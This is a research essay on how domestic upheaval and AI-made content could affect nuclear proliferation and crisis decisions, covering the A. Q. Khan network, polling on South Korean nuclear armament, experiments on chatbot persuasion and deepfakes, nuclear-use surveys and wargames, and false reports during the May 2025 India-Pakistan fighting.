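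From the late 1980s, Khan and his foreign business partners sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Libya also received a bomb design. In October 2003, American and allied officials stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Khan confessed on television the following February and said he had acted without the government's approval. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day.

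Feroz Hassan Khan, the retired brigadier, largely blames Pakistan's divided government of the 1990s for A. Q. Khan's nuclear sales. Scientists could take their requests to the president, the prime minister or the army chief, and none had final oversight. The programme was also exempt from ordinary controls so that it could evade foreign export bans. A. Q. Khan's laboratory could pay suppliers in unusual ways and move goods around the country without inspection, which allowed it to sell nuclear technology as well as buy it.

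The dates only partly support this explanation. The first sales to Iran took place around 1987, when General Zia-ul-Haq was both president and army chief. Deliveries to Libya continued for four years after Musharraf reunited civilian and military power in his 1999 coup. Political rivalry may have made the network harder to stop, but secrecy and Khan's independence seem to have mattered more.

How much Pakistan's leaders knew is still in dispute. Feroz Hassan Khan acknowledges that some politicians and civil and military officials who were supposed to protect the programme profited from the trade. He maintains that the Strategic Plans Division shut the network down and shared its findings with the United States and the IAEA. Critics inside Pakistan thought Musharraf had made A. Q. Khan, a national hero, take the blame for the army. Pakistan never let foreign investigators question A. Q. Khan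 in person, so they could not test the official account.

Khan withdrew his confession in 2008 and said that the army had supervised a shipment of centrifuges to North Korea. In 2011 The Washington Post published a letter, supplied by Khan, in which a North Korean official appeared to describe payments to senior Pakistani officers. The officers called it a forgery. Khan had an obvious motive to share the blame, but it is hard to see how heavy equipment could have left a military-guarded laboratory without some officers' help. There is fairly strong evidence that individual officers were complicit, but much weaker evidence that Pakistan's government approved all the sales.

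### Why insecure rulers might want a bomb

Narang and Sagan describe a "personalist paradox", in which personalist rulers are more likely than other leaders to seek nuclear weapons but less likely to succeed in building them. No party or cabinet can easily stop such a ruler from starting a secret programme. But a ruler who has weakened the ministries and promotes people for loyalty over skill will struggle to run a scientific project that takes decades.

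The evidence for the first half of the paradox comes largely from *Making it Personal* (Way and Weeks 2012), a draft of an article published in 2014. Earlier researchers had found that democracies and dictatorships were about equally likely to seek the bomb. Way and Weeks thought this comparison hid large differences among dictatorships, so they scored each regime on eight questions, such as whether the leader personally controlled the security forces.

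Like Arceneaux, they argue that nuclear weapons let a ruler who fears a coup deter foreign enemies without needing a strong army. They add that a nuclear programme gives military power to scientists, who have no troops. The weapons may also discourage foreign governments from supporting a revolt, because nobody could be sure who would get the weapons if the regime fell.

Way and Weeks used two lists of nuclear programmes covering 1946 to 2009. On one list, personalist regimes were pursuing nuclear weapons in 7 per cent of their years in power, compared with 2.1 per cent for all other regimes. On the other list, the figures were 5.4 and 2.7 per cent. These comparisons could be misleading, because a badly run programme that lasts for decades adds many years of pursuit. Libya, for instance, pursued the bomb from 1970 to 2003 without getting it.

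To deal with this, Way and Weeks also looked at the decision to start a programme on its own. In one version of the test, personalist regimes were about 2.5 times as likely as other regimes to start one in a given year. For example, if other regimes had a 0.2 per cent chance each year, personalist regimes would have a chance of about 0.5 per cent. Over 20 years, the chances would be about 4 per cent for other regimes and 10 per cent for personalist ones.

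The lists contain only 17 and 15 programme starts, so a few different decisions could have changed the result noticeably. If regime type had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance between 2 and 9 per cent of the time, depending on the version of the test.

It is less certain that personalist rulers tend to fail to build nuclear weapons. Iraq and Libya failed, but North Korea succeeded. Way and Weeks also count Stalin and Mao as personalist rulers, and both got the bomb. Stalin's Soviet Union had a large, capable bureaucracy, which suggests that weak institutions cause the failures more than one-man rule does.

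Personal rule is also different from upheaval. The Kim family has governed North Korea since 1948, so its programme may be a response to the fear of being overthrown more than to any revolt. *Recouping after Coup-Proofing* (Brown, Fariss and McMahon, 2016) used worldwide data from 1970 to 2001 and found that leaders who had weakened their armies to prevent coups compensated by seeking chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or by forming alliances. Powell linked some of the same precautions to fewer international disputes, so measures that make a ruler less likely to start a dispute might also make the ruler more likely to want nuclear weapons. However, chemical weapons are far easier to make than nuclear ones, and a leader who finds a strong ally may need neither.

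Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme began after domestic upheaval. In 1971 a disputed election led to civil war, India intervened, and the eastern half of the country became Bangladesh. Bhutto took power that December and told a meeting of scientists in January 1972 that he wanted a bomb. Domestic turmoil contributed to the decision, because the civil war had given India the opportunity to intervene. But Bhutto had been arguing for nuclear weapons since the mid-1960s, out of fear of India.

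Democratic governments can have domestic motives for building nuclear weapons too. In *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996), Scott Sagan argues that the weapons are tools in political and bureaucratic struggles as well as a means of defence. Upheaval can also end a programme. South Africa dismantled its bombs as apartheid was ending, and some observers suspect that its white leaders did not want to leave them to a black-led government.

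### Allies that doubt their protector

More than thirty countries rely on the American "nuclear umbrella", a promise that the United States would defend them with nuclear weapons if necessary. The promise gives them less reason to build their own. Narang and Sagan name South Korea, Japan and Germany among the allies that might eventually stop believing it.

South Korea has acted on such doubts before. In the early 1970s, Richard Nixon withdrew about 20,000 American troops from the country, partly because the Vietnam War was unpopular in the United States. President Park Chung-hee then began a secret nuclear weapons programme, which he largely abandoned after Washington threatened to reconsider the alliance. The case shows that a protector's domestic politics can push an ally towards the bomb, but also that the protector can use its influence to stop the ally from building one.

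In January 2023, President Yoon Suk Yeol revived official debate about a South Korean bomb when he said that the country might build its own nuclear weapons if the North Korean threat grew. That April, the United States and South Korea issued the Washington Declaration, which gave Seoul a larger part in nuclear planning. Perry World House's *Breaking Bad* describes the declaration as an effort to discourage a South Korean bomb as well as to deter North Korea. The current president, Lee Jae Myung, has rejected building nuclear weapons, partly because of the sanctions that would follow.

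The public is much keener. Support for a South Korean nuclear arsenal rose from 70.9 per cent in 2024 to 76.2 per cent in March 2025, according to *South Koreans and Their Neighbors 2025* (2025), an annual poll by the Asan Institute, a think tank in Seoul. The institute attributed the high support to repeated North Korean provocations and declining trust in the American nuclear umbrella. Donald Trump had returned to office two months before the poll. South Korea was also in a political crisis after Yoon declared martial law in December 2024 and parliament impeached him. The poll cannot separate the effects of these events.

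Declining trust does not easily explain the next year's results. The Asan Institute's *South Koreans and Their Neighbors 2026* (2026), based on interviews that February, reports that confidence that the United States would use nuclear weapons to defend South Korea rose by about 10 points to 59 per cent, while support for a national arsenal rose to a record 80 per cent. If people wanted the bomb mainly because they distrusted Washington, support should have fallen. Respondents rated Trump at 2.9 out of 10 but the United States at 5.9, so many apparently distinguish between the president and the country.

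Other answers suggest longer-term doubts. The share who would choose the United States over China fell by about 14 points, which the United States Studies Centre in Sydney interprets as uncertainty about American reliability. Fifty-two per cent supported a national arsenal even if American troops would leave as a result, which suggests that many South Koreans want more than a substitute for the alliance.

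Fear of North Korea does not fully explain the demand either. In August 2026 Gallup Korea found 65 per cent support for nuclear armament, according to The Korea Times' *65% of S. Koreans support nuclear armament* (2026), but only 39 per cent thought that North Korea could start a war. Of those who saw no such risk, 58 per cent still wanted nuclear weapons, compared with an implied figure of about 74 per cent among everyone else. If everyone had answered like the unworried group, support would have been only 7 points lower. Status and a wish for independence probably matter as well.

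*Majority of South Koreans Want Nuclear Arms* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that linked the Gallup result to Trump's decision to cut back joint military exercises. The decision may have worried people, but one poll cannot show that it changed their minds. The drop from Asan's 80 per cent to Gallup's 65 per cent does not show that support fell either, since the two organisations may have worded their questions differently.

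Statements by Polish and German leaders help to separate fear of Russia from doubt about the United States, because they show whose protection the leaders wanted. Poland's president, Andrzej Duda, asked in both 2022 and 2025 for American nuclear weapons on Polish soil, which makes sense for a leader who fears Russia but still trusts Washington. In March 2025 Prime Minister Donald Tusk told parliament that Poland should pursue opportunities related to nuclear weapons and was seriously discussing a French offer of protection. He mentioned changes in American policy as well as the Russian threat, so he probably had both concerns.

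Doubt about Washington was more explicit in Germany. Shortly before winning the February 2025 election, Friedrich Merz proposed talks with France and Britain about nuclear protection, and on election night he said that Europe should become independent of the United States. He later said that European weapons should supplement American protection and that Germany should not have its own nuclear weapons. Germany renounced such weapons in the 1990 treaty that allowed its reunification. It was therefore interested in relying on an ally's nuclear weapons, which would not increase the number of nuclear-armed states.

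Most of these doubts concern the policies of an elected American president, and a stable democracy can abandon an ally through an orderly decision. The evidence does not show that the 2021 Capitol riot, or any other American unrest, made allies want nuclear weapons. Public support for nuclear weapons in a poll also does not mean a government is close to starting a weapons programme.

### What AI could add

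There is no documented case in which AI-made content led a state to seek nuclear weapons or lose control of them. The closest recent episode is the false American intelligence report about a Chinese ship, but it did not lead to the spread of nuclear weapons.

Among allies, the most plausible route to proliferation is a campaign to change public opinion. In South Korea, support for a national arsenal has exceeded 54 per cent in every Asan poll on the question since 2010, long before convincing deepfakes existed, so a campaign would have little room to increase it. A campaign might have more effect on what people think the consequences of building a bomb would be. In 2026, support fell from 80 to 63 per cent when interviewers mentioned sanctions. In an earlier survey it fell from 60 per cent to 36 or 37 per cent, according to The Asia Business Daily's *60% of Citizens Support Nuclear Armament*.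 Advocates could falsely claim that sanctions would never come, while North Korea or China could exaggerate the consequences to prevent a South Korean bomb.

A forged video of an American president abandoning an ally could also increase allies' interest in having their own nuclear weapons. But Washington could quickly deny it, and real decisions, such as the reduction in exercises, would probably have more effect.

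False claims that a state is building a bomb could be more dangerous, because a rival might attack that state to stop it. Governments have misjudged nuclear programmes even without AI. In July 1972 an American diplomatic telegram reported that India had no plans to develop nuclear weapons, less than two years before its first nuclear test. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme.

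Before the invasion of Iraq, forged letters appeared to show the country buying uranium from Niger. The IAEA's experts found obvious mistakes in them, and its director told the United Nations in March 2003 that they were not authentic. The invasion still began less than two weeks later, because the case for war rested on many other claims. AI could help a forger avoid such mistakes, but it could not produce the buildings, equipment or traces of uranium that inspectors look for. A false accusation would be hardest to disprove in a country that had shut inspectors out.

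AI's effects on rulers' motives and on the leakage of nuclear knowledge and material are more speculative. A dictator who believed a fabricated story about a foreign plot might speed up a weapons programme, but dictators have also feared such plots without fabricated evidence. Chatbots could explain some of the engineering that A. Q. Khan's customers paid for, but a buyer would still need centrifuges and uranium. During a state's collapse, a thief could use convincing orders forged with AI to get material out of a storage site. The engineer who stole uranium near Moscow in 1992 didn't need forged orders, because checks were too lax to detect the theft.

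## Experiments on AI persuasion, nuclear opinion and crisis decisions

In an experiment, researchers decide who sees a message, so they can measure its effect more directly than historians or statisticians can. Experimenters have studied several of the links between AI-made content and a nuclear decision, but separately and with different people. Some participants argued with chatbots and others chose how to respond to an attack over Kashmir, but none of them commanded nuclear weapons.

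### Chatbots that argue about politics

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest tests of AI persuasion. The researchers asked 76,977 British adults to rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discuss it with one of 19 language models, and rate it again. The conversations lasted about nine minutes on average. Participants moved an average of 9.4 points further towards the model's position than people who had no such conversation. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 points if they had disagreed at the start.

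Participants who read a fixed 200-word argument written by AI moved by about 7 points, and a conversation with the same model was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive. Fabricated content in a crisis would mostly spread as posts, recordings and videos rather than conversations, so the 7-point figure is probably the better guide to its effect. Even that may be too high, because the researchers paid people to take part.

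The models persuaded people mostly with facts and figures. Models told to supply evidence did better than models that told stories or appealed to moral values, and tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point. In the most persuasive combinations, about 30 per cent of the models' factual claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average. Yet the inaccuracy itself did not seem to help. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A propagandist may therefore be able to persuade people largely with selective truths, which a deepfake detector would not catch.

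*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), published in Nature the same month, tested chatbots on voters before real elections. Ahead of the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 Americans each talked with a chatbot that argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. The chats slightly strengthened the views of people who already supported the chatbot's candidate and had a larger effect on opponents (Scimex, *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*). In Canada and Poland, opposition voters' attitudes and voting intentions moved by around ten percentage points (Particle News, *Peer reviewed studies find AI chatbots sway voters more than campaign ads*). About a third of the effect lasted more than a month, according to a summary of the paper. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). That could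 have put them on guard, in which case a hidden chatbot might have a larger effect, but it could also have made them more willing to listen.

AI now persuades people better than human experts do, at least in writing. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved them 4.6 points more. Professional fundraisers did worse than the debaters.

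The difference came from speed and volume. The AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders had made things up.

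Most of the effect faded. Among participants surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's influence had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is reassuring about a campaign that ends long before an election, but less so about a coup or a military standoff, which may be over within days.

### Recognising a forgery

People are poor at telling deepfakes from genuine material. In 2024 Alexander Diel and colleagues combined the results of 56 papers and found average accuracy of about 55 per cent, compared with 50 for guessing. Some tests may overstate people's skill. The images in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) included famous fakes, such as the Pentagon in flames and Trump under arrest, alongside fakes that had not gone viral. A participant could recognise a famous fake from the news without spotting any flaw in it.

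Deepfake videos can damage a politician's reputation even when viewers recognise them as fake. In 2021 Michael Hameleers and colleagues showed genuine or doctored videos of politicians to more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. One fake had Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, sympathising with the rioters who had stormed the Capitol. According to Petrova's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (2026), viewers found the fakes much less believable than the real videos but still thought worse of the politicians afterward. Fact-checks made people doubt the videos more but did not repair the politicians' reputations. The damage was greatest among the politicians' own supporters and had mostly faded by the end of the week.

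The Pelosi video hurt her standing but did not make Americans more sympathetic to the riot, and a leader's standing is only part of what keeps a government in power. However, the fakes were easy to doubt because they gave moderate politicians extreme lines and used voice actors. A forger with current tools could produce something more plausible, such as a general calmly announcing that the army had taken over.

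Outside the laboratory, people seem to judge recordings more by their own politics than by the recordings' quality. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examined comments on an AI-generated recording in which Sudan's army chief appeared to discuss an attack on civilians. Only 10.3 per cent of the comments raised the possibility that it was made with AI. Most commenters distrusted the recording, but mainly because the accompanying story clashed with their political views. People who comment online are not typical of the public, and are even less typical of army officers. But if officers in a divided army behaved the same way, each faction would believe the recordings that suited it, and better detection software would make little difference.

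### Claiming that real evidence is fake

In their experiments on the liar's dividend, Schiff and colleagues also measured how much support a politician gains by falsely calling a true story fake. Participants learned of a real politician's offensive or embarrassing remark, and some then read a statement, written by the researchers, dismissing the story as fake. In the two experiments that tested both written and video reports, the denial raised support for the politician by 0.15 to 0.24 standard deviations when the report was written. In the first of these, 44 per cent of participants opposed a politician who stayed silent, but only 32 to 34 per cent opposed one who called the story fake.

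The denial mostly failed against video evidence. The exception was in November 2022, when politicians who blamed their opponents for a supposed deepfake gained 0.14 standard deviations in support. The same tactic had failed in February 2021. Between the two experiments, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22 to 8 per cent, which may have made the excuse more believable. The later experiment also took place just after an election, when partisan loyalty was probably stronger than usual.

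A smaller German experiment, reported in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026), suggests that video has become easier to deny. In early 2024, 182 people, mostly students, watched genuine footage of an American state politician slurring a speech. Some then read an apology from the politician, and others read the politician's false claim that the video was a deepfake. Those who read the false claim rated the politician's leadership ability about 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who read the apology.

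That difference is large, but it exaggerates the benefit of lying. A politician who apologised was admitting to drunkenness at work, and the damage from that admission accounts for some of the gap. Only about 0.2 of the 1.2 points came from viewers suspecting that the video was fake. The participants also knew almost nothing about the politicians, whereas citizens usually have strong opinions of a ruler whose legitimacy is in question. Such a ruler would also have more to deny than a slurred speech. If soldiers fired on a crowd, the ruler would have to explain away bodies and hundreds of witnesses as well as the footage.

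### Whether fears of generative AI are overblown

In 2023, as concern about ChatGPT was growing, the researchers Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown. They wrote that AI would make false content more plentiful, but there was already far more of it than people cared to read. AI would make fakes more realistic, but forgers could already edit photographs and often succeeded with crude material. It could tailor messages to individuals, but there was little evidence that tailoring worked well, and the messages would still have to reach their targets.

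Two later findings support them. Tailoring added less than a point in the British experiments, and deepfakes attracted little attention in Canada's 2025 election. Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, ran a detector on images from 187,778 posts and classified 5.9 per cent of the election images as deepfakes. Most were harmless or had nothing to do with politics, and the harmful ones accounted for 0.1 per cent of all views on X. However, Canada is an easy test because it is a stable democracy, and the detector could have missed convincing fakes.

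The conversational experiments are harder to reconcile with the view of Simon and his co-authors, who were thinking mainly of content that people come across and can ignore. A chatbot, by contrast, can answer objections with a stream of claims, and it has turned out to be more persuasive than a champion debater. But it can only persuade people who talk to it. If a campaign got 2 per cent of a country's adults to spend ten minutes with a chatbot and moved each of them by 10 points, average opinion in the country would shift by only 0.2 points.

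The argument about limited demand is probably weakest during an upheaval. People who normally ignore politics look for news during a coup, when the government may be unable to provide any. None of the persuasion experiments took place in such conditions, so they don't measure how much more attention or trust people would then give a chatbot or forged video.

### What the public wants in a nuclear crisis

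Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino changed how researchers think about public opinion on nuclear weapons with a 2017 study of Americans. They presented respondents with a hypothetical war with Iran, which has no nuclear weapons, and found that a majority or near-majority, depending on the version, would support a nuclear strike to end it. Other studies found much less support when the enemy could retaliate with nuclear weapons, though India and Pakistan may be an exception.

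*Testing the Firebreak* (Koch, Karl and Wells, 2026) surveyed 2,000 Pakistanis door to door and 4,155 Indians by phone in early 2023. Respondents heard that the other country had attacked a military base in Kashmir, that their own army had fought back, and that the other country had then struck a base in their homeland. The second strike used a conventional bomb in roughly half the interviews and a low-yield nuclear one in the rest. The death toll was the same in both versions. Respondents then chose between a conventional and a low-yield nuclear strike in reply, and some could also choose a high-yield weapon that would kill several times as many people.

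The table shows the choices of people who had all three options.

| Respondents and the strike they heard about | Conventional reply | Low-yield nuclear reply | High-yield nuclear reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistanis, conventional strike | 51% | 38% | 12% |
| Pakistanis, nuclear strike | 24% | 45% | 31% |
| Indians, conventional strike | about 32% | about 40% | about 28% |
| Indians, nuclear strike | about 28% | about 40% | about 32% |

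About half the Pakistanis and two-thirds of the Indians were therefore willing to use nuclear weapons first. Graphic details about burns and radiation moved only about 5 per cent of Indians from a high-yield to a conventional response, and only when Pakistan had not used a nuclear weapon. The details had no clear effect in Pakistan. They did more to restrain people who felt much colder towards the rival's citizens than towards their own. Without the details, these people were 10 or 11 points more likely than others to choose the high-yield weapon, but the difference disappeared when the details were included.

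The experiment's design probably inflated support for nuclear use. Every option was a military strike, so respondents could not choose to negotiate or wait. They also did not have to face the enemy's response, and a low-yield nuclear weapon that kills no more people than a conventional one looks like little more than a more effective conventional weapon. Koch and colleagues note that a Gallup poll after the real crisis of 2019 found that most Pakistanis opposed using nuclear weapons first.

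The comparison between the two countries is also uncertain because people may give more careful, or more patriotic, answers to an interviewer at the door than to one on the phone. The main results exclude people who did not correctly recall which kind of strike they had been told about. Many Pakistanis seem to have assumed that India would use a nuclear weapon, and those who answered on that assumption were excluded only if they had been told about a conventional strike. The people who remained in the two groups may therefore have differed in more than what they had been told. The researchers report that their main findings also hold when everyone is included.

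The Pakistani result allows a rough estimate of how a false report of a nuclear attack could affect public support for a nuclear reply. Hearing that India had used a nuclear weapon raised support by about 26 points. If a forged video convinced one Pakistani in five of this, and they reacted as the respondents did, national support would rise by about 5 points. In India, the type of strike made little difference because so many people favored a nuclear reply anyway, so a similar forgery would hardly change support. The survey did not mention protests or a disputed leader, so it cannot show whether people want harsher retaliation when they distrust their own government.

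### What players do in wargames

A wargame gives people more time, more choices and colleagues to argue with. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes one run between 2018 and 2020 with 580 players, who acted in teams of four to six as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state. In the first scenario, a nuclear-armed neighbor stirs up an uprising in a semi-autonomous region, declares the region its own and threatens to defend it by any means. In the second, the neighbor invades, mobilizes its nuclear forces and considers using them first.

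The researchers varied what each team knew about the two sides' nuclear command systems. Some teams learned that they had a cyber weapon that would probably stop the neighbor from launching for a while. Others learned that the neighbor had such a weapon against them, that both sides had one, or that neither did.

| Who had the cyber weapon | Teams that put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Teams that used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
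|---|---|---|
| The team only | 41% | 21% |
| Both sides | 38% | 11% |
| The neighbor only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither side | 28% | 0% |

No team used a nuclear weapon in the first scenario, and only 9 per cent did in the second, even though the neighbor was invading. This contradicted many strategists' expectation that a government afraid of losing control of its weapons would fire them early. Overconfidence was more dangerous than that fear. Teams with the cyber weapon often combined it with air strikes or special forces raids on the neighbor's arsenal, and more than 30 per cent of the teams without the cyber weapon still included one in their second plan.

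The percentages imply that about eight teams used nuclear weapons, which is a small number to base a conclusion on. But all of them were among the 50 teams, out of 97, that had the cyber weapon. If the weapon had made no difference, the chance of this would have been about 0.4 per cent.

Some teams that feared their command system was vulnerable planned to let lower commanders launch nuclear weapons, or to automate the launch. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons if the neighbor launched a nuclear attack or successfully hacked the command system. A false report that hackers had broken in might lead a real government to take similar steps, which would be especially dangerous during a mutiny.

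The uprising makes this game more relevant than most to domestic instability, but every team faced it, so the results can't show what difference it made. The players also differed from a typical cabinet, as about 71 per cent were American and only 16 per cent described themselves as nuclear experts. Each team submitted one plan per scenario and never saw the neighbor respond.

Reddie and Goldblum (2023), in *Evidence of the unthinkable*, used a survey and a wargame to test whether a country is more likely to use nuclear weapons if it has "tailored" ones, such as low-yield warheads. In the survey, having these weapons significantly increased the likelihood of escalation. The effect was weaker in the wargame, SIGNAL, but both methods suggested that people use low-yield weapons in place of larger ones.

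One possible reason is that survey respondents pay less attention. When Schneider and colleagues gave survey respondents the same scenario as players of their online game, 73 per cent of the respondents answered questions about it correctly, compared with 97.5 per cent of the players. Rautenbach (2025) argues in *Play to prevent* that wargames are more realistic because choices have consequences within the game. But players still know that nobody will die. Proud Prophet, an American wargame held in 1983, ended in a simulated nuclear war, while no real crisis has ended in a nuclear war. The difference between Reddie and Goldblum's results is a reason to distrust surveys, including the one on Kashmir, as forecasts of what a government would do, but it doesn't prove that the wargame was right.

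Neither of these wargame experiments tested how officials respond to false information during domestic unrest. To find out, researchers could give four sets of teams the same foreign crisis. Two sets would govern a calm country and two a country in revolt, and one set in each pair would receive a forged report that the rival was preparing to attack. If the forgery caused more nuclear alerts in the countries in revolt than in the calm ones, that would be evidence that upheaval makes governments easier to deceive.

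### From an opinion to a protest or an order

People can change their minds about a government without acting on it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots could get people to act, using 14,779 British adults. The chatbots tried to persuade participants to sign real petitions, on subjects that included nuclear disarmament. Signing meant entering a name and email address on a separate website. Compared with a neutral chat, the persuasive chats raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

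The chatbots that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, practically zero. With so few combinations, the result is still compatible with a true correlation of about 0.5. But the second experiment found no clear connection either, and the fact-heavy approach, which works best for changing opinions, produced the fewest extra signatures there. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it.

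The second group matters more to a government facing unrest, because an uprising depends on mobilizing supporters. But signing a petition takes a minute and carries no risk, while a protester may lose a day's pay or get shot. If persuading someone to protest is a hundred times harder than persuading them to sign, a chatbot that talked to a million sympathisers would add about 2,000 people to a demonstration. An opinion poll would not detect so small a change, but 2,000 more people could block a road and perhaps provoke the police.

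Public opinion is even further removed from an order to use nuclear weapons. Two-thirds of Indian respondents chose a nuclear response to a conventional strike, but only 9 per cent of the wargame teams used nuclear weapons against an invader. The nationalities, scenarios and options all differed, so the gap does not measure how much more careful leaders are than the public. The teams also faced no pressure from voters or protesters.

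Researchers disagree about whether real leaders would listen to the public on nuclear use. Koch and colleagues cite work on both sides, and argue that politicians in India and generals in Pakistan closely follow public feeling about the other country. But a leader who feared the public's anger would have many ways to satisfy it short of a nuclear strike, such as ordering an air raid or closing the border. Public opinion could have more influence on whether a leader who has promised revenge accepts a ceasefire, because of audience costs, the loss of support a leader risks by backing down from a public commitment.

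## Fabricated and false reports in real crises, 2016 to 2026

Officials who believe a false report in a real crisis may order an attack, whereas participants in experiments know that their answers have no real consequences. The most useful evidence is therefore what officials in real crises believed, what they did about it, and how they learned they were wrong. Governments rarely publish this information, but the public record is fairly complete for May 2025, when India and Pakistan attacked each other for four days while television and social media spread invented news of a coup, the destruction of a port and several surrenders.

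### The fighting in May 2025

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, a resort in Indian-administered Kashmir. India accused Pakistan of organising the attack and suspended a treaty on sharing river water. Pakistan denied involvement and warned that diverting the water would be an act of war. Shortly after midnight on 7 May, India struck nine sites that it called terrorist infrastructure. It avoided military targets, but the sites at Muridke and Bahawalpur were deeper inside Pakistan's Punjab province than any that India had attacked since 1971, according to the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025).

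Pakistan responded within hours by shooting down Indian aircraft. It claimed to have shot down six, and the Stimson Center found evidence for up to four. The table shows how the exchanges spread. Its counts of places attacked come from *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict*, an analysis by NBR, an American research institute.

| Date | India | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| 7 May | Strikes nine sites | Shoots down several aircraft; sends drones to 15 places that night |
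| 8 May | Attacks radar sites with drones | Sends missiles and drones to 36 places |
| 9–10 May | Strikes air defences and air bases | Fires short-range ballistic missiles with conventional warheads |
| 10 May, evening | Ceasefire | Ceasefire |

The fighting killed fewer than 200 people. *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange* (Kimball and Liang, 2025) calls it the worst direct violence between the two countries since the Kargil War of 1999. Yet the Stimson Center found fewer open nuclear threats than in many of their earlier crises. The most ambiguous nuclear signal came from Pakistan's own government. On the morning of 10 May, the military told journalists that the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which controls the nuclear arsenal. Later that day, the defence minister, Khawaja Asif, said that no meeting had taken place or was planned.

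### Invented victories and an invented coup

An Indian journalist and the channel Sudarshan News shared a video in which Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, the spokesman for Pakistan's army, appeared to admit that the army had lost two fighter jets. AI had generated the admission. Other AI videos showed the prime ministers of India and Pakistan conceding defeat. The longest-running AI campaign on the Pakistani side used images that supposedly showed an Indian pilot, Shivangi Singh, in captivity.

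Khan, Raj and Khan (2025) collected 1,200 posts from several platforms for *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War*, their report for the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, a think tank in Washington. They found that the most common kind of false content from both India and Pakistan was old or unrelated footage with a new caption. Posts presented footage of Israeli strikes on Gaza as Indian strikes on Pakistan, and footage of a plane crash in Philadelphia as an attack on Karachi. People also passed off clips from combat video games as air battles. Khan and colleagues did not publish the share of posts that used AI.

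AI content may have reached more people than its share of posts suggests. The most viewed example that Khan and colleagues cite, an AI image of the Rawalpindi cricket stadium in ruins, drew 9.6 million views on X. The most popular video-game clip they cite drew 2.2 million. A drone had come down near the stadium on 8 May, which probably made the image easier to believe. However, the researchers chose striking examples, so these figures do not show how many views AI content received overall.

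Khan and colleagues looked closely at 437 posts on X, of which 179 came from verified accounts and only 73, about one in six, carried a Community Note, a correction that X users write and rate. They had searched for hashtags and keywords that fact-checkers were already following, so they would probably have missed a convincing fake that nobody had caught. The share of all false posts that were corrected may have been even lower.

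Television made the stories look official. Republic TV reported that the Indian navy had destroyed Karachi's port, and Times Now Navbharat reported that the Indian army was marching into Pakistan (Khandekar, 2025, *How the Indian media's falsehoods impacted lives during its fighting with Pakistan*). A cabinet minister, Kiren Rijiju, shared the Karachi story with a photograph of a 2023 naval exercise. The port's managers denied the story, but some Indian newspapers still printed it the next day. One anchor apologised nearly 12 hours after the broadcast, according to the magazine SAAG. The navy later said it had prepared to strike Karachi but never did. The false story was therefore plausible, and a Pakistani officer who heard it would have had reason to take it seriously until someone checked the harbour.

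The false report of a coup in Pakistan is the closest real match to the danger posed by false information about upheaval in a nuclear-armed state. An Indian journalist received a message claiming that a coup was under way and that Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir, was under arrest. The journalist posted the claim on X, and major networks soon broadcast it, according to Geo News' *Washington Post examines disinformation in Indian media amid war with Pakistan*. Some channels also reported that Indian forces had taken Islamabad. Munir was still in command, and the government promoted him to field marshal later that month.

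There is no sign that Indian commanders believed the story, but if they had, they might have feared that nobody controlled Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Some Indian officials may even have helped to spread such stories. According to Global Voices' *Fake visuals, defamed civilians, and fabricated wars* (2026), one told The Washington Post anonymously that misinformation was a deliberate tactic. Nationalist accounts were just as open about using it, and one told its followers, "If the news damages Pakistan — true or false — amplify it." Such a campaign is dangerous because the officials who start a rumor are not always the ones who have to judge whether it is true.

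Pakistan's media and government did much the same. State media claimed that Pakistan had destroyed an Indian S-400 air defence system. The government lifted its long ban on X as the fighting began, and accused India of firing missiles that fell near the Indian city of Amritsar, a claim the Stimson Center thinks was fictitious. At least one fake fooled a senior official. On 15 May, five days after the ceasefire, Foreign Minister Ishaq Dar told the Senate that a British newspaper, The Daily Telegraph, had praised Pakistan's air force as the king of the skies, apparently relying on a forged front page that had spread online.

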